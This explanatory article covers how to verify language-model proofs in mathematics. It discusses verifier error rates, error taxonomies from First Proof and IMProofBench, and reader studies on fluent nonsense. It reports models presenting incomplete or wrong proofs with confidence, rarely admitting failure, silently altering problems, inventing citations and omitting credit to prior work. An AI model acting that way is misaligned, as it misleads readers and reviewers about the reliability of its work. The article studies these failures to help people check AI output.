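# How to verify language model output in specialist technical fields

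## What has to be checked in a technical text, and what a check can show

A language model is a program trained to continue text, usually with further training to answer questions and solve problems. The best models now write technical text in mathematics, physics and other specialist fields that looks like professional work, and much of it is correct. Verifying such a text means finding out whether a reader can rely on it. A specialist who has a week for it can often do this by reading closely, but most readers who need an answer lack the knowledge, the time or both.

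Suppose someone with school mathematics gives a chatbot an open problem and gets back a ten-page proof, with numbered lemmas and a bibliography, that they can't follow. Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, when Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, got a model to prove a 60-year-old conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. "I don't even know what this problem is," he told Scientific American, which reported the story in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the proof later passed a check by computer, and Nature reported that its strategy surprised specialists. Price could have learned very little of this from the proof itself, so it had to come from other people and software.

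### Four separate questions

Judging a proof involves four separate questions. Does the text mean anything, and if so, which statement is it a proof of? Is it correct? Is it new? Does it matter?

A sentence can be grammatical and use a field's vocabulary but still assert nothing, for instance because a key term has no definition. It can also have a clear meaning that differs from the one the reader had in mind. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier steps or from established results. In practice, correctness has degrees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, had about 30 mathematicians referee AI solutions to research problems, and told them to treat a gap as minor if they would trust a competent colleague to close it without a second review. Whether a result is new depends on the existing literature, so it can't be determined from the proof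 alone. Its importance depends on what people in the field wanted to know.

A technical text often passes one check and fails another. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) recalls in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians have long received a steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that were perfectly meaningful, and important if true, but wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but its answers, though useful, were not new. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of those problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), because the model had found existing papers that he did not know about.

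Importance is the hardest of the four to judge. In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that any polynomial map from complex space to itself with an inverse near every point also has an inverse overall. The counterexample settles the question in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is famous, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that experts mostly care about two dimensions, where it is still open. People also disagree about whether a correct proof has much value if nobody understands it. Tao would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it. That standard is reasonable for a journal, but an engineer who only needs to know that a bound holds could accept a verified proof without an explanation.

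*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the best count of how many answers pass each check. The team ran a research agent on 700 problems that Bloom's database listed as open. The agent's checker, also a language model, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these and found 63 correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 correctly answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one, because a technical term had two standard meanings or a condition had been lost in transcription. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions seemed new, but the team's experts thought none amounted to a research paper by itself.

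Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. Judging correctness took less time. At one point they counted nine solutions as new. One problem had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to realize that they had solved it.

### Who can check, and what each can settle

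A verifier is any person, model or program that accepts or rejects a piece of work. A non-expert is a reader who cannot check the content directly, like a chemist reading number theory. Non-experts can settle simple facts outside the content, such as whether a cited paper exists, but must otherwise decide whom to trust. A specialist can in principle answer all four questions within one field, slowly and with some mistakes. Another language model can quickly give an opinion on all four, but its approval alone settles none of them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using models for economic theory, states that "A verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it". A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can settle whether that formal proof is valid.

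Mathematicians rarely write in such a language. They write informal proofs in ordinary sentences and equations, leaving out steps that an expert can fill in. Before a proof assistant can check one, a person or a model has to translate it, and the translation may change the meaning. Adam Mickiewicz University's lecture notes, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in this work), identify the accuracy of this translation as the one thing the software cannot guarantee. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

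In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel (2026) concludes that when checking a formal derivation takes no effort, the remaining work is to judge the statement and its significance, and the number of qualified readers limits how much of it can be done. The DeepMind results fit this well, since a proof assistant would have accepted faithful formal versions of all 63 correct answers, including the 50 that missed the point.

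Most technical work still depends on peer review, in which other experts in the field assess a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before that assessment, so its appearance online is almost no evidence that anyone has checked it. Reviewers are usually volunteers, and there are too few of them. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, says that editors often struggle to find a single referee even for excellent papers.

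### Writing has become cheap and checking has not

First Proof, the project behind the refereeing exercise above, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. First Proof (2026) reported that in the October 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered ten problems for $36 and got seven right. The best system, which makes many calls to Astra and other models, got nine right for $1,888. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the answers. With five systems and ten problems, there were at most fifty solutions, so grading each one took more than a day of expert time on average, whereas Astra's answers had cost $3.60 each.

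Whoever checks an informal proof has to reconstruct the missing steps and can't safely skip any, because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. A model, meanwhile, can add another five pages for pennies. Wrong proofs used to take their authors weeks to write, which limited how many anyone had to read, but that limit no longer holds. Tao reports that the Erdős database already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to vouch for, and that several submitters said they were not qualified to check them.

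Some results are still easy to check. Weinreich says the Jacobian counterexample is easy to verify by hand, though it is hard to see where it came from. A reader has to compute one determinant, confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and check that the polynomials give the same output at two different points. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds more generally that discovery is the hard part where an easy, exact test exists, while elsewhere the limit is establishing that an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing.

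Readers short of time have always judged a text by the quality of its writing. This was some evidence, though never strong, because a person who could write ten pages in the idiom of a field had usually spent years in it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this signal had changed, using 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, estimated which papers were model-assisted from word patterns in the abstracts, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without a model's help, but with a worse chance among model-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same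 reversal.

These are correlations, the detection method is imperfect, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the reversal may not have lasted. But there is now even less reason to rely on the old signal, because polished prose takes no effort. Tao adds that human authors tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that readers can use these to see where to slow down. Model prose can lack such traces or even mislead. The referees in Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly found routine steps written out in meticulous detail and the most difficult ones glossed over.

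### What an acceptance is worth

Every verifier can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong work that it accepts, and the false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct work that it rejects. The names vary between fields. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the computer science terms "soundness" for resistance to false claims and "completeness" for the acceptance of true ones. *Theorist Toolbox* calls a missed error a "false negative" because it uses "positive" to mean an error found.

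How far to trust a proof that has passed depends on both rates and on the base rate, *b*, the share of the work that was correct before any check. Suppose a hypothetical verifier with *r* = 5% and *f* = 40% checks 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct. It accepts 95 of the correct proofs and 360 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 95 of the 455 accepted proofs, or about 21%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 proofs are correct instead, it accepts 475 correct proofs and 200 wrong ones, so about 70% of the accepted proofs are correct.

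In general, the verifier accepts a fraction *b*(1 − *r*) of all the work correctly and a fraction (1 − *b*)*f* by mistake, which gives:

**share of accepted work that is correct = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)f]**

The figures below, also invented, keep *r* at 5%.

| Base rate *b* | *f* = 40% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 21% | 68% | 91% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
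| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

A verifier's usefulness depends on how much of the material it checks is correct. If a checker is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs, but only one proof in ten is correct, about a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong. With so few correct proofs, the false acceptance rate *f* affects the share of accepted proofs that are correct much more than the false rejection rate *r* does. When *f* is 40%, cutting *r* from 5% to zero raises that share from 21% to only 22%, while halving *f* instead raises it to 35%. The harm from false rejections is that nobody looks again at the correct work they exclude.

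The formula also shows why good prose is a poor test of correctness. A reader who accepts whatever is well written will accept correct and incorrect model output at about the same rate. Then *f* is about 1 − *r*, the formula reduces to about *b*, and acceptance gives almost no information about whether the output is correct. If the incorrect output is better written, it will make up a larger share of what the reader accepts than of the original set.

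Base rates vary enormously in practice. In the October round of First Proof, Astra got seven answers out of ten right, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none. If the hypothetical verifier with *f* = 40% checked these answers, about 85% of those it accepted from Astra would be correct, and all of those it accepted from the Kimi system would be wrong. Ten problems are too few to estimate either system's base rate precisely, and the rate would change with the difficulty of the questions. It also depends on whether a system submits its weak attempts, which is why the organizers introduced negative marks for wrong answers.

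Much of this usually stays unknown. In the DeepMind study, about 31.5% of the gradable answers that the checker accepted were correct, or 6.5% if only answers to the intended question count. Nobody graded the answers it rejected, so *b* and *r* cannot be calculated, but *f* can be bounded. The checker accepted 137 wrong answers, and at most 637 of the 700 answers were wrong, since 63 were known to be correct, so *f* is at least a fifth.

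A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Passing the 21% pile through another verifier with the same invented rates would raise the share to about 39%. If the second verifier makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 21%. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma that would pass through the whole procedure undetected because the model proposing a result and the model checking it both accept the lemma.

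## The errors to expect when a model writes research mathematics

A language model's training has two main stages, and each affects which errors a verifier should look for.

### How a model learns to write proofs

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, including many scientific papers. Training adjusts the model when it gives the actual next word a low probability. Most words in a mathematics paper follow from its form, such as "let", "it follows that", the numbering of the lemmas and the layout of the bibliography. Far fewer depend on whether the mathematics is right. For example, the truth of a 200-word lemma may depend on whether one word is "equivalent" or "singular". A model that knows how papers in the field are written can predict nearly all the other words, so guessing that one has little effect on its overall accuracy.

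For this reason, a model learns the form of a proof well before it can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. A better grasp of the mathematics does improve its predictions a little at this stage, because most published statements are correct and calculations follow rules.

Two models from 2022 show what training on scientific text could achieve and where it fell short. Meta trained Galactica on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts, and offered it as a tool for writing literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. Meta took the public demo down after three days, after users had posted fluent, authoritative-sounding articles with false content and invented references. Google made Minerva by training a general model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva solved about half of a standard set of high-school competition problems, far more than earlier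 models. However, its developers had no automatic way to check its reasoning, and they found that some right answers came from wrong arguments.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program compares the final answers with the known one, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This discourages reasoning that sounds right but leads to a wrong answer, so models get better at calculating carefully, testing special cases and abandoning a bad start.

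A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer whose argument has a gap, and gives an honest "I could not solve this" the same zero as a confident mistake. Research problems also often ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. Developers know about this weakness. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee described a model that was then being trained mainly to think more rigorously.

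### Four kinds of error

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the errors in AI proofs into four kinds. It draws on the pilot round of First Proof, in which mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and then explained how the best public models had gone wrong.

Invented citations are the best-known error. On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one seems to have cited an entirely made-up paper. A reader can catch this error by looking for the source, without following the argument.

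When a model relies on a premise without proving it, a checker has no source to look up. Martin Hairer asked a question about Φ⁴₃, a probability measure from quantum field theory that describes a random field in three dimensions. He asked whether shifting every field by a fixed function produces a measure equivalent to the original, meaning that the two agree on which events have probability zero. The two measures are mutually singular, which means that each gives probability one to a set of fields to which the other gives probability zero.

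The model answered that they were equivalent. It started by claiming that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". This claim is false in three dimensions. The question was designed to test this point, and the rest of the model's argument followed correctly from the false claim.

A model can also change the problem without saying so. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and excluded trivial answers whose rules already use that distribution. The model offered the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method whose rules use the distribution. Other attempts replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family for which the answer was already known.

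In the Google DeepMind study of Erdős problems, about four in five of the correct answers missed the intended question. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four open problems that the system solved on its own, while the team counted five apparently new solutions.

The last kind of error is a gap between local steps and a global conclusion. Mohammed Abouzaid's question was about smoothing a surface with corners, subject to a geometric condition. The model showed correctly that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, after moving the neighbourhood of the corner into a standard position. It never checked that these moves agree where neighbourhoods overlap. Without that check, the conclusion may fail for the whole surface, just as a Möbius strip has only one side although every small piece of it has two. Abouzaid considered such gaps especially insidious because the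 proof looks complete.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, write eight proofs on three of the ten questions to see whether the same errors recurred. All eight proofs failed. Software extracted 22 citations and matched 16 to real papers. The other six remained unresolved, and none was confirmed to be invented. Reading the proofs by hand showed that each depended on at least one unproved claim.

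They also built a detector for such claims, which searched for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument" and had another model judge each hit. All five of the claims it confirmed were real errors, but it missed four of the eight proofs entirely because the premise came with no such phrase. In one of these, the model had applied a real theorem to a case that didn't meet its conditions.

Eight proofs are too few to show much about how common each kind of error is. For all three questions, the mathematicians had also already reported invented citations or unproved premises, which made finding them again more likely. The examples behind the taxonomy are better evidence, since they come from the people who wrote the problems.

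In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a longer list, which they compiled while building a system in which several models plan, write and check proofs. They had experimented with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Their list mixes errors in the finished text with faults in how a system works.

| Failure mode in *QED* | What happens | Counterpart in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee |
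|---|---|---|
| Citation hallucination | The model invents a theorem or source, or misstates a real one | Invented citation |
| Misallocated effort | It proves routine steps at length and passes over the hard one with "clearly" | Unproved premise |
| Problem modification | It adds an assumption, weakens the conclusion or proves a special case | Changed problem |
| Unstable plans | It switches to a new strategy whenever a step gets difficult | None |
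| Context contamination | The model that wrote the proof also checks it, and accepts its own reasoning | None |
| Unfocused verification | A single checker with too many tasks misses serious errors | None |
| Single-model bottleneck | One model's blind spots affect the whole system | None |

The two papers agree on three kinds of error but seem to disagree about how common invented citations are. An and colleagues report that "a high percentage" of the unchecked citations in their experiments had some fault, but they give no figure. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found no confirmed inventions among 22 citations.

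Much of this difference probably comes from what each team counted. An and colleagues included real papers that did not contain the cited statement. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's software checked only for a matching surname or a similar title, so it would have passed those papers. It also passed a bibliography entry that gave Ravenel the wrong initials.

### How often models fail, and how rarely they admit it

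Estimating how often each type of error occurs requires a larger sample and graders who know the problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems from 44 mathematicians. Each problem asks for a proof, and another specialist reviewed it before it was included. Of these problems, 23 are open research questions. The models could search the web, run code and use mathematical software. Each problem's author then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, from 0 for no progress to 3 for a full solution, and marked the types of error.

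In the current version, GPT-5.4 did best, completely solving an estimated 49% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 46%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 32% each. The mathematicians did not grade every model on every problem, so a statistical model filled in the missing scores, and the leading models' results have a standard error of about seven percentage points. Grading proofs also involves judgement, and mathematicians who graded the same answer gave it the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models would presumably do better.

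The graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of the solutions, which Schmitt and colleagues thought a professional in the area would be unlikely to show. Faulty logic, usually an unjustified assumption or an implication that does not hold, was much more common and appeared in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Every other type of error appeared in less than 20%.

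A wrong proof often contained just one confidently stated mistake that made the problem much easier, such as a false claim said to follow from a "well-known result". Sometimes different models made the same mistake, so a user who checked one model's answer against another's would have found that they agreed, and trusted the answer more. Where Schmitt and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, they found no sign of deliberate concealment.

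The models almost never declined to answer, even on the open problems, although users strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing wrong proof. This fits training that gives no credit for admitting failure. Because the models so rarely declined, about half of what GPT-5.4 presented as solutions were not complete, and the wording of an answer gave little indication of whether it was.

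Larger systems deal with this by adding a checker and discarding most of what the model writes. The checker in *QED* accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later accepted all 17. The checker in the Erdős study also rejected most answers, but most of those it accepted were wrong. A system that rejects most of its output may therefore still deliver mostly wrong proofs, and the only way to find out is to grade the proofs it delivers.

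Scores on final answers are a poor substitute for grading the proofs. Forty of the *IMProofBench* problems have follow-up questions that a program can mark, and GPT-5.4 scored 75% on those questions. Across these problems, the correlation between the marks for final answers and the grades for proofs was 0.51. A model that often reaches the right answer may therefore be unable to prove it.

### First Proof: from self-assessment to refereeing

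The February 2026 pilot of First Proof had no common grading procedure. Developers ran their own models and published the attempts, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems commented on them, as did other mathematicians. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later it wrote that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had initially believed its answer to problem 2, a question in representation theory, was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further community analysis.

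OpenAI thus believed a wrong proof until outside readers corrected it, even though it has expert mathematicians on its staff. The model also had help with its five likely successes. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted answers to six of the ten problems from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which also produced the Erdős answers.

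The second round of First Proof had stricter rules and tested only publicly available models. OpenAI and three academic groups entered. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. They let minor gaps pass, as journals do when they "accept with minor revisions". *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that First Proof assesses exposition and attribution separately from correctness.

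A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University did best, with six or seven correct answers out of ten. It was built around ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which got four or five on its own, and could call models from Anthropic and Google when it made no progress. The scores are ranges because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious. With only ten problems, each borderline decision changes a score by ten percentage points.

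Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in query charges. Even correct proofs often failed to credit earlier work. "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism," Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American. Neither taxonomy lists missing credit as an error, perhaps because a proof can be correct without it, but the omission makes it harder for a reader to tell whether the result is new.

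### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a published result. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

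About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release. In its introduction to the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can learn little about how the model produced the rest or why it failed to solve the other 3,600 problems.

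OpenAI made its first withdrawals on 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. It withdrew three because of a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. According to OpenAI's account in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two relied on. The proofs in those two therefore failed even if every step written in them was sound.

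Other results in the release also depend on each other. One 62-page manuscript gives a negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three papers independently has a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that the whole proof holds is then 0.9³, or about 73%. If a referee checks the 62 pages and confirms that they are sound, the chance rises only to 0.9², or 81%. To be confident in the theorem, somebody has to check the other two papers as well.

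By 10 October OpenAI had repaired fourteen more manuscripts. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal for research at this level. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November, gives the same totals of three withdrawn and fourteen revised, which together make up 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts.

That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate, since people find errors only where they look for them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a model referee that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the main conclusions survived revision. Some of these papers may be among the fourteen that OpenAI revised. If the eleven are typical, most of the manuscripts contain a nontrivial mistake, but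 the main result can usually be saved.

### Meaningless text is now rare

A reader who cannot follow a proof may suspect that it is a meaningless string of the field's fashionable terms, which would be worse than a local mistake. Galactica could produce text like that. Current models rarely seem to do so when they write mathematics, although none of these studies counted such cases directly.

There is fairly good indirect evidence that the mathematics models write is usually meaningful, even when it is wrong. Neither taxonomy includes a category for meaningless text. In the Erdős study, mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of the 212 answers, which would have been hard to do if the arguments asserted nothing. On *IMProofBench*, GPT-5.4 made at least some progress on 91% of the problems, and most models showed they knew the background needed to understand them.

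One exception was a model's answer to a pilot question by Daniel Spielman, which stated a correct bound but followed it with a proof sketch so vague that Spielman thought it unlikely to work. Scientific American also reports that a basic model without a checker, when given an unsolved problem, will either respond that the problem is too hard or invent a nonsensical solution or citation. Developers and academic groups now use other models to check such drafts and send them back, so users of these combined systems probably see less nonsense than the underlying models produce.

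Most of the wrong proofs described above make sense but have a local flaw. The false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure uses its terms correctly and is precise enough for an expert to refute. The sign error was in an argument clear enough for someone to find it within a day. A reader who checks only for nonsense can be falsely reassured, because even a wrong proof usually has defined terms and connected steps.

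Current models also prove major theorems, so a famous problem in a paper's title is no longer enough reason to expect a mistake. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which held that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n*. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument.

In August, OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all with Lean certificates. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first example of a group that is not sofic, meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate it. Researchers in the field have suggested that key ideas came from their own unpublished work, but that dispute is about credit and does not affect the proofs' validity.

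The October release with the sign error also contained a 199-page proof, with a Lean certificate, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude and released as a Lean formalization.

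## Judging a technical text by reading it without expertise

A non-expert who reads a wrong proof usually can't find the false step. They can only judge how fluent, technical, long and confident the text is, and whose name is on it. Each of these surface cues helps only if it appears more often in correct work than in wrong work. Psychologists have tested most of them by varying them in lectures or explanations while keeping the content fixed. Nearly all of that research is older than current language models, and none of it used proofs.

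### Delivery and credentials

In the early 1970s Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They coached him to contradict himself, make up words and refer to unrelated subjects, then introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, with an impressive invented biography. Armstrong (1980) recounts that 55 people heard the talk across three occasions, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Nobody realized that the lecture was nonsense, even with half an hour for discussion.

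The magazine Significance reports that everyone in the audience at a training conference agreed on the questionnaire that Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% agreed that he had organized his material well. This group had only 11 members, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online forum discussion, so 90% means ten people.

The questionnaire had no question about whether people had understood the talk. A commenter in the forum points out that a speaker can seem interested in his subject and give plenty of examples while talking nonsense, so some of the favourable answers were accurate. Some written comments, such as "Too intellectual a presentation", may have been polite ways of admitting confusion.

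Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, ran a better-controlled experiment. The same actor recorded six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory, covering 26, 14 or 4 teaching points with either lively or flat delivery. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question test. When the delivery was flat, the average rating fell from 48.7 for the lecture with 26 teaching points to 34.4 for the one with 4. When it was lively, the rating fell only from 58.0 to 53.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody introduced the lecturer, so delivery can raise ratings without credentials.

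The students' ratings had some basis. At every level of content, students who saw the lively version did better on the test. Those who saw the lively lecture with four points averaged 9.5, the same as those who saw the flat one with 26. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the lively delivery had taught students more or only made them try harder on the test. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes a 1976 follow-up in which some students knew about the test in advance. Their ratings of lively lectures still did not reflect how much the lectures covered or how much the students had learned.

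*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) describes a replication that showed the original film to several groups of students. The students again rated the lecture favourably, but when asked what they had learned, they did not believe they had learned anything. People can therefore enjoy an empty lecture and still notice that it taught them nothing. Noticing this is less useful for judging a proof, because a reader with only school mathematics would also learn nothing from a correct paper in algebraic topology.

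### Irrelevant jargon

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who lacks the knowledge. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw versions that also attributed the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

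The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was included. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones overall.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience (*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, 2024). The added neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, a surprisingly small difference. Experts were not significantly better than other participants at telling the two apart, and some gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the result.

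The effect also depends on the example. In the same team's classroom experiment, 887 students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge, and the irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to +2. But Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, as summarized by Väth and colleagues, found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they judged how convincing an explanation was.

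Brain images add little to the persuasive effect of neuroscience text. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, describe an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings of explanations, but adding a picture of a brain did not raise them further. Michael and colleagues (2013) pooled the original study of brain images with ten new experiments and concluded that an image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. The words therefore seem to matter more than the scientific look of the page. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that name a phenomenon, even if the name explains nothing.

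Jargon can also impress readers when the text has no content. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked about 280 undergraduates to rate the profundity of sentences that software had randomly assembled from spiritual buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. People who reflected less before answering tended to give higher ratings. It is easier to read meaning into such sentences than into a lemma, so the result is weak evidence about how people read mathematics.

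### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, directly tested the effect of equations. He recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

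One of the two abstracts each participant read ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation whose symbols matched nothing in the abstract. Half the participants saw it in the first abstract and half in the second.

| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
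|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities, social science, education and similar fields. It made no clear difference to those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, and there were too few participants from medicine to show an effect either way. The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

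An average advantage of 4.7 points is modest compared with the standard deviation of 21 in individual differences. Eriksson also didn't test a version with an irrelevant sentence in plain words, so some of the effect may come from the extra sentence rather than the mathematics.

It is also one experiment in a field where many results fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes new tests of claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers replicated. The neuroscience effect is better supported, with dozens of experiments behind it.

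Scientists may not be able to safely judge mathematics outside their own field. Eriksson chose abstracts that a general reader could follow, so someone used to equations could notice that the symbols referred to nothing. A chemist who reads a number theory paper may do no better than Eriksson's humanities graduates did.

### When difficult writing counts against the author

Difficult wording can also make readers think less of a text, as Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006. He took personal statements by applicants to graduate school and replaced many of the words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students who read the more complicated versions were less willing to admit the applicants. In another experiment, readers thought a sociology dissertation's author was more intelligent when its abstract used simpler words.

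In an earlier study, Armstrong asked 32 faculty members to rate passages from management journals, in versions that had the same content but were easier or harder to read. They judged the research more competent when the passage was harder to read.

The two results may be compatible. A reader of a personal statement can see that simpler words would have worked, and blames the writer. A reader of a journal expects difficulty and may take it as a sign of serious work. Neither researcher tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in who the readers were and what they had to judge. If the explanation is right, a language model's prose benefits from both effects, because its sentences are easy to read while its technical terms still suggest depth.

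### Telling real titles from random ones

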